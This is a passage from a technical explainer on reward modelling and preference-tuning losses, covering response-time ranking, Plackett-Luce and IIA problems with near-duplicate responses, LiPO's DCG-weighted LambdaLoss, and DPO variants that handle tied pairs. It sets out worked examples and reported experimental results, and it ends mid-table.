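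Sawarni and colleagues proved that for linear rewards, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times removes this exponential growth. They tested the method on preferences between images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to a new person's preferences from a few examples, but that choices with response times are enough if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

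Real response times also depend on how fast someone reads, how long the text is and whether the annotator took a break. The *ResponseRank* method (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit these effects by comparing times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by the same annotator on texts of similar length. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. Because it uses only the order, it needs no formula for converting seconds into rewards.

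The loss is the Plackett-Luce model applied to comparisons instead of responses. Let $d_1,\dots,d_k$ be the reward differences between chosen and rejected responses, with the fastest judgment first. The loss is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{d_j}}{1+e^{d_j}+\dots+e^{d_k}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of zero, which is always ranked last. This pushes every real difference above zero, so that the reward model also predicts the choices correctly. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the pairwise logistic loss.

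Suppose a group contains two comparisons, with reward differences of 2 and 1. The loss is 0.72 if the faster judgment has the difference of 2, and 1.53 if the slower one does. The pairwise logistic loss totals 0.44 in both cases.

ResponseRank can learn the strength of preferences from an order because the order ranks comparisons against one another. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under certain conditions, a complete ranking of differences in utility determines the utilities, except for their zero point and unit. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. A developer could ask annotators whether correcting the dose matters more than improving the toast. They could answer without giving a number, and the two developers in the proof would give different answers.

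Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on synthetic data, with simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. It matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on how the simulation produced choices and response times. With all the data, it ordered 77.7% to 82.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76.3% to 77.7% for Bradley-Terry. When the researchers shuffled the response times, ResponseRank's accuracy fell below Bradley-Terry's, to between 67% and 69%. The full training sets had only 50 comparisons, and the researchers designed the simulation so that stronger preferences tended to produce faster choices.

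The researchers then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. They took the preferred response in each pair from one randomly selected judgment. They tried several signals of preference strength and averaged the results over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the benchmark in Nvidia's comparison.

| Training signal | Score on RewardBench 2 |
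|---|---|
| Choices only (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Response time did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring strength. The times recorded in MultiPref also included writing justifications and filling in other ratings, which probably hid much of the signal. For any one annotator, the time spent on a comparison typically had a correlation of only −0.08 with agreement among the four annotators, and of 0.47 with the length of the text. Response time might work better on a form with a single question.

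Agreement matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several judgments per pair, and the Bradley-Terry model saw only one. To separate the effect of this extra information from that of the loss, Kaufmann and colleagues also trained a model with the logistic loss, using the agreement scores as soft labels. This raised the logistic loss's score by only 0.5 points, so most of the gain seems to come from ranking the comparisons. They evaluated only reward models on language tasks, so it is unclear whether a language model tuned with these rewards would give better answers.

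Like the choice share, agreement and response time measure how easily people can tell two responses apart, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. An annotator can spot a typo in a second but may need several minutes to check a dose. If ResponseRank sorts these two judgments by time, the preference about the typo counts as stronger, and training gives that pair the larger reward difference. A language model tuned on those rewards would tend to favour correct spelling over a correct dose when it couldn't achieve both. Willingness to pay can reverse that order, provided the annotator notices the wrong dose.

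## Ranked lists and graded scores in LiPO

An annotator who has read a prompt and several responses can rank the responses with little extra reading, so ranking is an efficient way to learn more from each prompt. ListMLE trains a language model on the order of the list. *LiPO*, Google's 2024 framework, recommends a loss that also uses a numerical grade for each response and the model's current ranking of it. Each addition requires assumptions that a loss for single pairs doesn't.

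### The probability of a ranking

In the painkiller example, A is plain and correct, B is polished and correct, and C is polished but gives a dangerous dose. Suppose an annotator who likes brevity ranks them A, B, C. The Plackett-Luce model, which ListMLE uses, treats this ranking as two successive choices, in which A is chosen over B and C, and then B is chosen over C. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, these choices have probabilities of 67% and 73%, so the full ranking has a probability of 49% and the loss is 0.72.

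Implicit rewards all start at zero, so the six orders are equally likely and the loss is $\log 6$, or 1.79. The first training step pushes A's reward up with a strength of 0.67, B's up with 0.17 and C's down with 0.83. B's push is small because the first choice, where A is picked, lowers B's reward, which partly cancels the increase from the second choice, where B is picked. As with a single pairwise label, the loss for one ranking keeps falling as the rewards spread apart, so the ranking sets no limit on the differences between them.

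### Near-duplicates on a list

In the first choice, A wins with probability $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C})$. B's chance has the same denominator, so the ratio of the two is simple:

$$\frac{P(A\text{ first})}{P(B\text{ first})}=e^{r_A-r_B}$$

The odds between A and B are therefore the same whatever else is on the list. Economists call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how it fails with guesses about a person's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at one half, but a model that gives all three guesses the same reward puts "dog" at one third.

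The same thing can happen with the painkiller answers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the polished answer, B, and 40% prefer the plain one, A. The list also contains B2, a copy of B with one word changed. If annotators report only their favourite, A gets 40% of the choices, while B and B2 get 30% each. The rewards that fit these shares put A ahead of B by $\log(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29, although most annotators prefer B to A.

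Full rankings produce the opposite error. Now 60% of the rankings put A last and 40% put it first, with B and B2 in random order. The Plackett-Luce likelihood is highest when B's score is $\log 2$, or 0.69, above A's, which predicts that 67% of annotators would choose B over A, although only 60% ranked B higher. The model treats B's and B2's wins over A as separate evidence, but both come from the same taste for polish. The last column of the table assumes that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the reference model generates A and B equally often.

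| What annotators report | Reward of B minus reward of A | Tuned model's preference |
|---|---|---|
| The better of A and B | 0.41 | B, 58 times as often as A |
| The best of A, B and B2 | −0.29 | A, 18 times as often as B |
| A full ranking of A, B and B2 | 0.69 | B, 1,024 times as often as A |

Xu and colleagues tested the second case with a real reward model and one prompt, a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one otherwise. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the list had one such answer or three.

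A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the test choices correctly. After training on lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to give the GPT-3.5 answers higher rewards. This happened because the short GPT-3.5 answer won 30% of the time, while the three informative GPT-4 answers split the remaining votes and won about 23% each. The test was narrow, with one prompt and simulated annotators, but vote-splitting requires only that annotators care about the kind of answer and not its exact wording.

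The problem can get worse when a language model already writes mostly what people like, because the responses they like then compete with one another in the same list. Xu and colleagues analyse lists of responses of two kinds, where each annotator prefers one kind and is indifferent among responses of that kind. Let $\zeta$ be the share of responses that are of the kind the majority prefers. When annotators pick a favourite from lists of three, the paper's formula gives the majority's kind the higher reward only if more than $(1+\zeta)/3$ of annotators prefer it. If 80% of the responses are of that kind, it needs 60% support on lists of three and 76% on lists of eight.

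Duplicates can also distort losses that use only pairs. The original SLiC compares the probabilities of individual texts without dividing by the reference model's probabilities. If one idea has ten phrasings and another has a hundred, making each phrasing equally likely gives the second idea ten times the total probability. Xu and colleagues argue that this favours longer answers, because they have more possible phrasings. This may partly explain why SLiC's summaries kept getting longer when Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human choices. Implicit rewards avoid this problem because they scale the reference model's probability for each phrasing, so an idea's total probability starts from the reference model's total.

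### Duplicates in pairwise data

Xu and colleagues suggest breaking each list into pairs as a heuristic fix. This works for A, B and B2. Annotators choose B and B2 over A 60% of the time each, and split evenly between B and B2. Giving B and B2 the same reward, 0.41 higher than A's, fits all three comparisons, so the duplicate does no harm.

The repair depends on the Bradley-Terry model fitting the choices. In an earlier example, 70% of annotators chose A over B, 70% chose B over C and 70% chose C over A, and the pairwise logistic loss gave all three equal rewards. If someone adds a copy of C, such as a paraphrase, and collects every pair equally often, A loses to two responses instead of one, and B beats two instead of one. The new fit gives B a reward 0.40 higher than A's, although 70% of annotators still choose A over B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that used to give both equally often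 would then give B about 56 times as often as A.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning on pairs has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. They propose giving each response a weight $w$ and multiplying the loss for each pair by the weights of its two responses. A response's weight is the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. In practice, a language model converts each text into a point in space, and the distance between two points is used to measure how much the texts differ in meaning. A copy therefore takes most of its weight from the original. If C and its copy each get half of C's old weight, the rewards in the cyclic example become equal again.

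To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, adding the near-duplicates barely changed the averages. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, so it doesn't show how common such duplicates are in real datasets.

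The proof assumes that texts close together in this space have similar value to every annotator. An answer about painkiller dosing with one wrong digit is a counterexample, because it may be very close to the correct answer. The weighted loss would then give little weight to the comparison between them, even though that comparison may matter more than any other.

Economists have models that relax IIA for lists. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) discusses the nested logit, which sorts similar options into groups. An annotator would first choose between plain and polished answers, then between B and B2, so the copy would draw choices only from B. As of July 2026, applying this model to preference tuning was still an open direction. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) considers the probit, which allows the random parts of people's preferences for different options to be correlated.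 The probit requires estimating more quantities, 44 for eight options compared with 8 for the ordinary logit.

Another approach changes what the tuned model should maximise. In an example with simulated preferences from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a conventionally trained model gave nearly all its probability to whichever of two options the majority preferred. When researchers added a third option, the model switched to the other of the original two. A maximal lottery, a mixture of options that no other option beats on average, did not change.

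### Grades and discounted cumulative gain

ListMLE ignores how much better one response is than another. In *LiPO*, Liu and colleagues compare two lists whose responses have labels of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), where a higher label means a better response. ListMLE treats both lists identically because they have the same order. It also imposes an order on responses with equal labels.

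Their preferred loss uses discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, a measure of search results. For a response with label $\psi_i$ at position $\tau_i$,

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}$$

The numerator is the gain, which grows exponentially with the label. The denominator is the rank discount. A response keeps its full gain in first place, 63% of it in second, 50% in third and 32% in eighth. In search, the discount reflects that fewer users look at results further down the page.

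Suppose an annotator grades the painkiller answers 5 for B, 4 for A and 1 for C. Their gains are 31, 15 and 1, and the ideal order B, A, C has a DCG of 41.0. Swapping B and A, which are both correct, lowers the DCG to 35.1. Swapping A and C, the dangerous answer, lowers it only to 39.1. DCG therefore penalizes swapping two correct answers at the top about three times as much as swapping a correct answer with a dangerous one further down.

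A swap changes DCG abruptly, so a model can't learn directly from the measure by gradual adjustment. LambdaLoss instead applies the pairwise logistic loss to every pair in the list, weighted by how much DCG would change if the two responses traded places:

$$\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

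The scores $s$ are implicit rewards. The positions come from sorting the model's current scores, not from the labels, so the weights change during training. Because each position depends on the whole list, the loss is listwise even though it is a sum over pairs.

In the first list, the top and bottom responses have gains of 0.986 and 0.007. If the model ranks them first and third, their discounts differ by 0.5, so the pair's weight is about 0.49. In the second list, the gains differ by only 0.02, so the same ranks give a weight of 0.01.

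| Pair | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom | 0.49 | 0.010 |
| Top and middle | 0.21 | 0.004 |
| Middle and bottom | 0.05 | 0.001 |

A model trained with LambdaLoss therefore learns about fifty times as much from the first list. Within that list, the top-middle pair has four times the weight of the middle-bottom pair, although the labels in both pairs are equally far apart. Most of that difference comes from the rank discount. Using natural logarithms would multiply every weight by 1.44 and leave the ratios unchanged.

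### What the grades measure

The exponential gain gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale than to improvements near the bottom. On a scale from 1 to 5, moving from 4 to 5 adds 16 to the gain, while moving from 1 to 2 adds only 2. That makes sense for someone looking for the single best web page, but for medical advice the step from dangerous to merely unhelpful probably matters most. The effect is much milder in LiPO because its labels run from 0 to 1, so a small step at the top counts about twice as much as the same step at the bottom. The choice of scale therefore changes how much relative weight the loss gives to each improvement, even if the annotator's opinion stays the same.

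LiPO uses an AI model to compare each response on the list with every other and estimate its probability of winning each comparison. The response's label is the average of these probabilities. This label is another choice share, so it also has the typo problem.

Each label is relative to its own list, so it doesn't measure quality across prompts. Eight dangerous answers to one question can have the same labels as eight excellent answers to another. LambdaLoss still treats labels from different prompts as comparable, because it gives a prompt more influence on training when its labels are more spread out. A developer could use absolute grades instead, but then, as with HelpSteer2's ratings, a 4 would have to mean the same thing on every prompt.

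A language model also uses its scores differently from a search engine. The search engine shows a whole page of results, so it makes sense to count each result by its position. A chatbot usually gives one answer, which it draws at random according to its probabilities. The expected value of that answer is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,u(y)$$

where $u(y)$ is the value of a response. Positions play no part in this formula, and an unlikely response can dominate the total if it is harmful enough.

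Sorting by implicit reward doesn't show which answer users will see most. Suppose the reference model gives the dangerous answer C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. After some training, the shares are 60% for C, 18% for A and 22% for B. Sorting by implicit reward puts B first, A second and C last, so DCG is perfect, but most users still get the dangerous dose. LambdaLoss would keep widening the gaps between the implicit rewards, since its logistic term never reaches zero. But with eight responses and equal differences in gain, it gives a pair in the last two positions only a twentieth of the weight of a pair in the first two.

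DCG fits best-of-n sampling better than ordinary generation, because in best-of-n the user sees only the top response. For ordinary generation, a developer might prefer a gain that falls steeply for the worst labels and a discount that doesn't shrink at the bottom. The LambdaLoss framework allows both changes. Liu and colleagues found that the standard DCG weights did better than holding the gain, the discount or both constant, but they didn't test weights that emphasise the worst responses.

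### LiPO's experiments

The main experiments covered summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant in dialogues from Anthropic's HH dataset. For each prompt, a T5 language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses. An 11-billion-parameter model, trained earlier on human choices, compared the responses and supplied the labels, so no person ranked the lists. This model matched held-out human choices 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue, so the labels include its mistakes.

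Liu and colleagues then trained the small model with seven losses on the same lists. The pairwise losses used all the pairs from each list. The table shows the percentage of the tuned model's responses that beat a reference response, according to the labelling model and a separate AI judge, PaLM 2.

| Loss | Summaries: labelling model | Summaries: AI judge | Dialogue: labelling model | Dialogue: AI judge |
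|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Pointwise logistic | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| ListMLE | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

ListMLE did no better than DPO, so treating the list as a whole wasn't enough to improve the model. LambdaLoss came first in every column. The AI judge's figures each have an uncertainty of about one point. By those figures, LambdaLoss had a small lead on summaries and beat DPO by three points on dialogue. The AI judge's results deserve more weight than the labelling model's, because the labelling model also chose which checkpoint of each run to evaluate.

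The pointwise losses probably did poorly because of their units. Squared error trains the implicit reward to equal the label. With $\beta$ at 0.05, as in these experiments, a label of 0.5 trains the model to make an average response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. Even the worst response on a list of eight, with a label of about 0.06, is trained to become 3.5 times as likely. The pointwise logistic loss maps a label of 0.5 to an implicit reward of zero, which is more sensible, and it did better. But both losses need an absolute level for each response, which implicit rewards don't have.

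Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also compared the outputs. They preferred LambdaLoss's summary 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and ListMLE's 16%, with no preference in the remaining cases. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training with an 11-billion-parameter model, LambdaLoss's advantage nearly disappeared, with raters choosing its summary 27% of the time and DPO's 25%.

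A third dataset, OpenAssistant, had rankings from people but no grades. With three responses per prompt, the labelling method turns every ranking into the same three labels: 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. LambdaLoss can't learn preference strength from these labels, so any advantage must come from its position weights. LambdaLoss beat the reference response 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for DPO and 23.5% for ListMLE. On 155 test prompts, its lead over DPO is two or three prompts, too few to show whether the position weights help.

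### Listwise methods in 2025 and 2026

Later results for ListMLE are more favourable. Jin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 and Mistral models for three rounds on UltraFeedback and found that ListMLE and LambdaRank, the method from which LambdaLoss developed, generally beat pairwise losses. Other researchers kept search measures but changed how the loss uses them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two such methods, OPO and DRPO, which use normalised DCG, a list's DCG divided by the highest value its labels allow. A perfect ranking therefore scores 1 whether the answers are excellent or barely acceptable. DRPO also adjusts the margin between two responses according to their positions.

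*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) uses another form of the softmax loss. It trains the model to match a distribution over the whole list, but builds that distribution from several dimensions of quality with adjustable weights. A developer can then set how much accuracy counts relative to style instead of leaving the balance to a single overall grade.

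*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) instead tests a model that uses only the order of responses. In this model, called Mallows-RMJ, every prompt has a central ranking, and the chance of choosing a response falls by a fixed factor $\phi$ for each response ranked above it. If $\phi$ is 0.5, three responses have chances of 57%, 29% and 14%. In a pair, the better response is chosen 67% of the time, whether the worse one contains a typo or a dangerous dose. Unlike Bradley-Terry, the model doesn't link choice share to preference strength, and Tang and Feng argue that this makes the method more robust to noise.

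The Mallows-RMJ model also violates IIA, but it still mishandles duplicates. If B beats A 60% of the time and a copy of B takes second place in the central ranking, A's chance of coming first falls from 40% to 21%. It should stay at 40%, because the annotators who want a plain answer still prefer A.

In the experiments, a reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. Length-controlled win rates adjust for the AI judge's preference for longer answers.

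| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The Mallows-RMJ model trained on the top two responses beats DPO by 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by less than one after adjustment for length, so much of its apparent advantage may come from longer answers. Adding pairs to DPO made it worse here, whereas LiPO's pairwise losses generally gained from longer lists. Ranking more than the top two responses didn't clearly help the Mallows-RMJ model either. With the top four, it scored 51.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.4 on Arena-Hard. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of weaker responses is harder to judge and adds noise. But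 if that order separates an unhelpful answer from a dangerous one, leaving it out removes information that a safety-minded developer would want.

Several methods build on the Plackett-Luce model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) allows for errors in the recorded ranking, and *MoPLEx* (2026) fits several Plackett-Luce models at once to represent different objectives. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives the Plackett-Luce likelihood within reinforcement learning.

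Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, replace the sequence of choices with two weights for each position, one for its role as a preferred response and one for its role as a rejected response. In one version of their method, f-RPO, the loss for a list of three is proportional to

$$-\tfrac23\,\sigma(r_1)-\tfrac19\,\sigma(r_2)+\tfrac79\,\sigma(r_3)$$

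where $r_1$ is the implicit reward of the best response and $r_3$ that of the worst. The worst response has the largest coefficient, so training initially pushes it down harder than it pushes the best one up. The push fades as a reward moves far from zero in either direction.

Haldar and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's probabilities and the target order, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the correlation was 0.03 before tuning. After the same number of training steps, it was 0.10 with pairwise DPO, 0.11 with DPO's Plackett-Luce version and 0.15 with this version of f-RPO. Most of the gain over DPO therefore came from changing the listwise loss rather than from moving from pairs to lists. An AI judge also compared each tuned model with its untuned base. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, f-RPO won 81% of comparisons,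 Mallows-RMJ 59% and Plackett-Luce 57%. The differences were much smaller for Llama 8B, the largest model in that test, where the figures were 55%, 51% and 49%.

As in LiPO, a reward model produced these rankings. Haldar and colleagues kept only the lists where neighbouring responses had clearly different scores, so their results don't show how f-RPO would handle a list with two responses of nearly equal quality.

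## DPO with ties

Two responses can be equally good, but most of the losses described so far can't use pairs judged to be tied. LambdaLoss skips pairs with equal labels, and DPO needs one response in each pair to be marked as preferred.

### How ties disappear

Many ties are lost before training begins. HelpSteer2's form had no tie option, so annotators who saw no difference had to call one response slightly better or mark neither as valid, and Nvidia excluded the "neither" judgments. Wang and colleagues also excluded the 22% of pairs whose averaged labels rounded to zero. No annotator could enter a zero, so these pairs are ones on which annotators disagreed. For example, if two annotators find the first response slightly better and a third finds the second slightly better, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero.

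Developers also discard close pairs on purpose. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Meta, as reported in 2024, dropped weakly labelled pairs when tuning Llama 3 with DPO. Qwen2's developers sampled several responses to each prompt and had a reward model pick the best and the worst, which leaves few close pairs. Both methods give DPO the clear winners it needs, but they throw away judgments that someone has already paid for.

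### The case for forcing a choice

Wang and colleagues left out the tie option so that annotators would have to choose and would look harder for small differences. The consistent preferences they found in 45.5% of equally rated pairs suggest that such differences are often real. A tie option would probably have hidden some of them.

Forcing annotators to choose between equally good answers does little harm when there are many labels. If they pick at random, each answer wins half the time, and the pairwise logistic loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. But if each pair has only one label, the random picks cancel out only across pairs that the model treats as similar.

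In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) give an example from a version of UltraFeedback prepared for DPO. Two answers correctly state that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. The dataset still marks one as preferred, and that answer happens to end with a claim of 95% confidence. A model trained on enough pairs like this could learn to state its confidence, even though GPT-4 didn't score the answer higher for doing so.

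Forced choices may also make the Bradley-Terry model look better than it is. Chen and colleagues suspect that guidelines ruling out ties have pushed annotators' judgments towards the model's assumptions. If so, a good fit to the resulting data is weak evidence that people always have a preference.

### Two models of a tie

Statisticians worked out how to include ties decades ago. One can picture the Bradley-Terry model as an annotator who perceives the reward difference $d$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$, which follows a logistic distribution, and picks the first response whenever $d+\varepsilon$ is above zero. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold of perception, $\alpha$. Their annotator picks the first response only if $d+\varepsilon$ is above $\alpha$, picks the second only if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie. Since the logistic distribution is symmetric,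 the probabilities are

$$P(\text{first})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{second})=\sigma(-d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(d-\alpha)-\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The usual parameter is $\nu=e^{\alpha}$. With $\nu$ at 3, the threshold is about 1.10. Two equal responses then win 25% of the time each and tie the other 50%. At a reward difference of 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. With $\nu$ at 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. (Adding more thresholds gives the ordinal model that Afsharrad and colleagues applied to HelpSteer2.)

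Roger Davidson started in 1970 from Luce's choice axiom, which includes the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If "tie" is just one more option on the form, adding it shouldn't change the odds between the two responses, which should stay at $e^d$. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. At a reward difference of 2, $e^d$ is 7.4, but their model makes a win about 16 times as likely as a loss. Davidson kept the odds at $e^d$ and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

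$$P(\text{first})=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu_D},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu_D}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu_D}$$

When $\nu_D = 1$, equal responses again tie half the time, and the probability of a win simplifies to $\sigma(d/2)^2$. The model behaves as if the annotator judged the pair twice independently, using half the reward difference each time, and declared a tie whenever the two judgments differed.

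| Reward difference | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

Neither model fits real votes very well. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both to Chatbot Arena data and found errors above 10% on ties. Letting the tie parameter vary with the pair of chatbots reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. Davidson's model is also doubtful for this data because it starts from Luce's axiom, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the axiom fails for similar chatbots in the Arena. How readily people declare a tie evidently depends on what they are comparing, as well as on how far apart the scores are.

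### Dropping ties or splitting them

If a developer drops ties, the pairwise logistic loss still recovers the right reward difference under Davidson's model, because the remaining wins and losses have odds of $e^d$. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties exaggerates the difference.

The alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena's researchers did in earlier work. On average, this has the same effect as making indifferent annotators pick at random. The table shows the reward difference that a model would learn with the pairwise logistic loss if the true difference were 2, with $\nu = 3$ and $\nu_D = 1$.

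| Treatment of ties | If Rao-Kupper is true | If Davidson is true |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Split them, or pick at random | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that random picks always shrink the learned difference under Rao and Kupper's model. The learned value is

$$\hat d = d+\log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-d}}$$

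The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$. When $\nu$ is 3, its size never exceeds 0.51, and small reward differences shrink by about a quarter. When $\beta$ is 0.1, learning a reward difference of 1.61 instead of 2 reduces the factor by which tuning favours the better response from 485 million to about 10 million. Liu and colleagues propose correcting for the shrinkage when training on data from forms without a tie option.

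Their proof assumes that annotators choose at random when they would rather declare a tie. If annotators instead follow their slight preferences, even those below the threshold, the first response wins whenever $d+\varepsilon$ is above zero. This happens with probability $\sigma(d)$, so the plain loss recovers the true difference without correction. The consistent preferences between equally rated HelpSteer2 responses suggest that forced choices contain some information about these slight preferences, so the full correction may be too large.

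In the Arena, ties are most common between closely matched chatbots, where they matter most. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) analysed pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive (non-tied) votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs in which each chatbot won between 40% and 60% of the decisive votes. At the 10th percentile of leads, where the chatbots are hard to tell apart, the lead over an even split was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped, 10.5 with ties split, and 9.3 with every tie counted against one fixed side.

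Lee calculates that reliably detecting leads of these sizes takes 186, 300 and 385 judgments. Part of the increase arises because the figure of 186 excludes ties. If a fifth of votes are ties, a tester would have to collect about 230 votes to get 186 decisive ones.

A tie is also better evidence about two responses than about two chatbots. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predict ties better than how close the chatbots' ratings are. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by a relative 1% to 3%. A tie may therefore result from the question and reveal little about the chatbots' general ability. Preference tuning, however, learns from the two responses themselves, and a tie is a direct judgment of them.

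### Tied pairs in DPO

Chen and colleagues put both tie models into DPO by replacing the Bradley-Terry probability in its loss. In the Rao-Kupper version, the loss for a pair with a winner is $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, where $d$ is now the difference in implicit reward. This is the margin loss from Llama 2 with the same margin, 1.10, for every pair. For a tied pair, the loss is $-\log P(\text{tie})$, and its slope is

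$$\sigma(\alpha+d)-\sigma(\alpha-d)$$

The slope is zero when the rewards are equal. If training on other pairs has moved the two rewards 2 apart, the tied pair pulls them back together with a slope of 0.67, compared with 0.23 in Davidson's version. Plain DPO would need an arbitrary winner for the same pair, and it would push equal rewards apart with a slope of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues tested these losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ wrote 32 translations of each source sentence, and an automatic metric, BLEURT, scored them against a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For plain DPO, they counted the slightly higher-scoring translation in the tied pair as the winner. The data for summaries of Reddit posts had no obvious ties,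 so they trained a model with DPO and, for each post, treated the pair with the smallest reward difference as a tie.

Adding tied pairs to plain DPO made its results worse at nearly every distance from the reference model, on all three test sets. During training on Chinese-to-English translation, the reward differences on tied pairs barely grew, and those on clear pairs grew much less than they did without ties. Models trained on both clear and tied pairs with the tie-aware losses did about as well as plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the reference model.

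The exact solution for DPO helps explain the pull towards the reference model. If annotators choose each response half the time, the choice odds are 1, so the tuned model should keep the reference model's ratio between the two responses' probabilities, whatever the value of $\beta$. Half the pairs in the translation data were ties, so half the data pulled the model towards its original ratios. The effect was weaker for summaries, where ties made up a much smaller share. This pull may be useful to a developer who wants to change the model's style while preserving its other abilities, since the model reaches the same measured quality with less change.

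Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models on 3,980 new clear pairs and 3,980 new tied pairs. The table shows the results with $\beta$ at 0.1, giving each reward difference as an average followed by its standard deviation. For the last two columns, they classified pairs with the Davidson model in the bottom row and the Rao-Kupper model in the other rows.

| Training | Reward difference, clear pairs | Reward difference, tied pairs | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised |
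|---|---|---|---|---|
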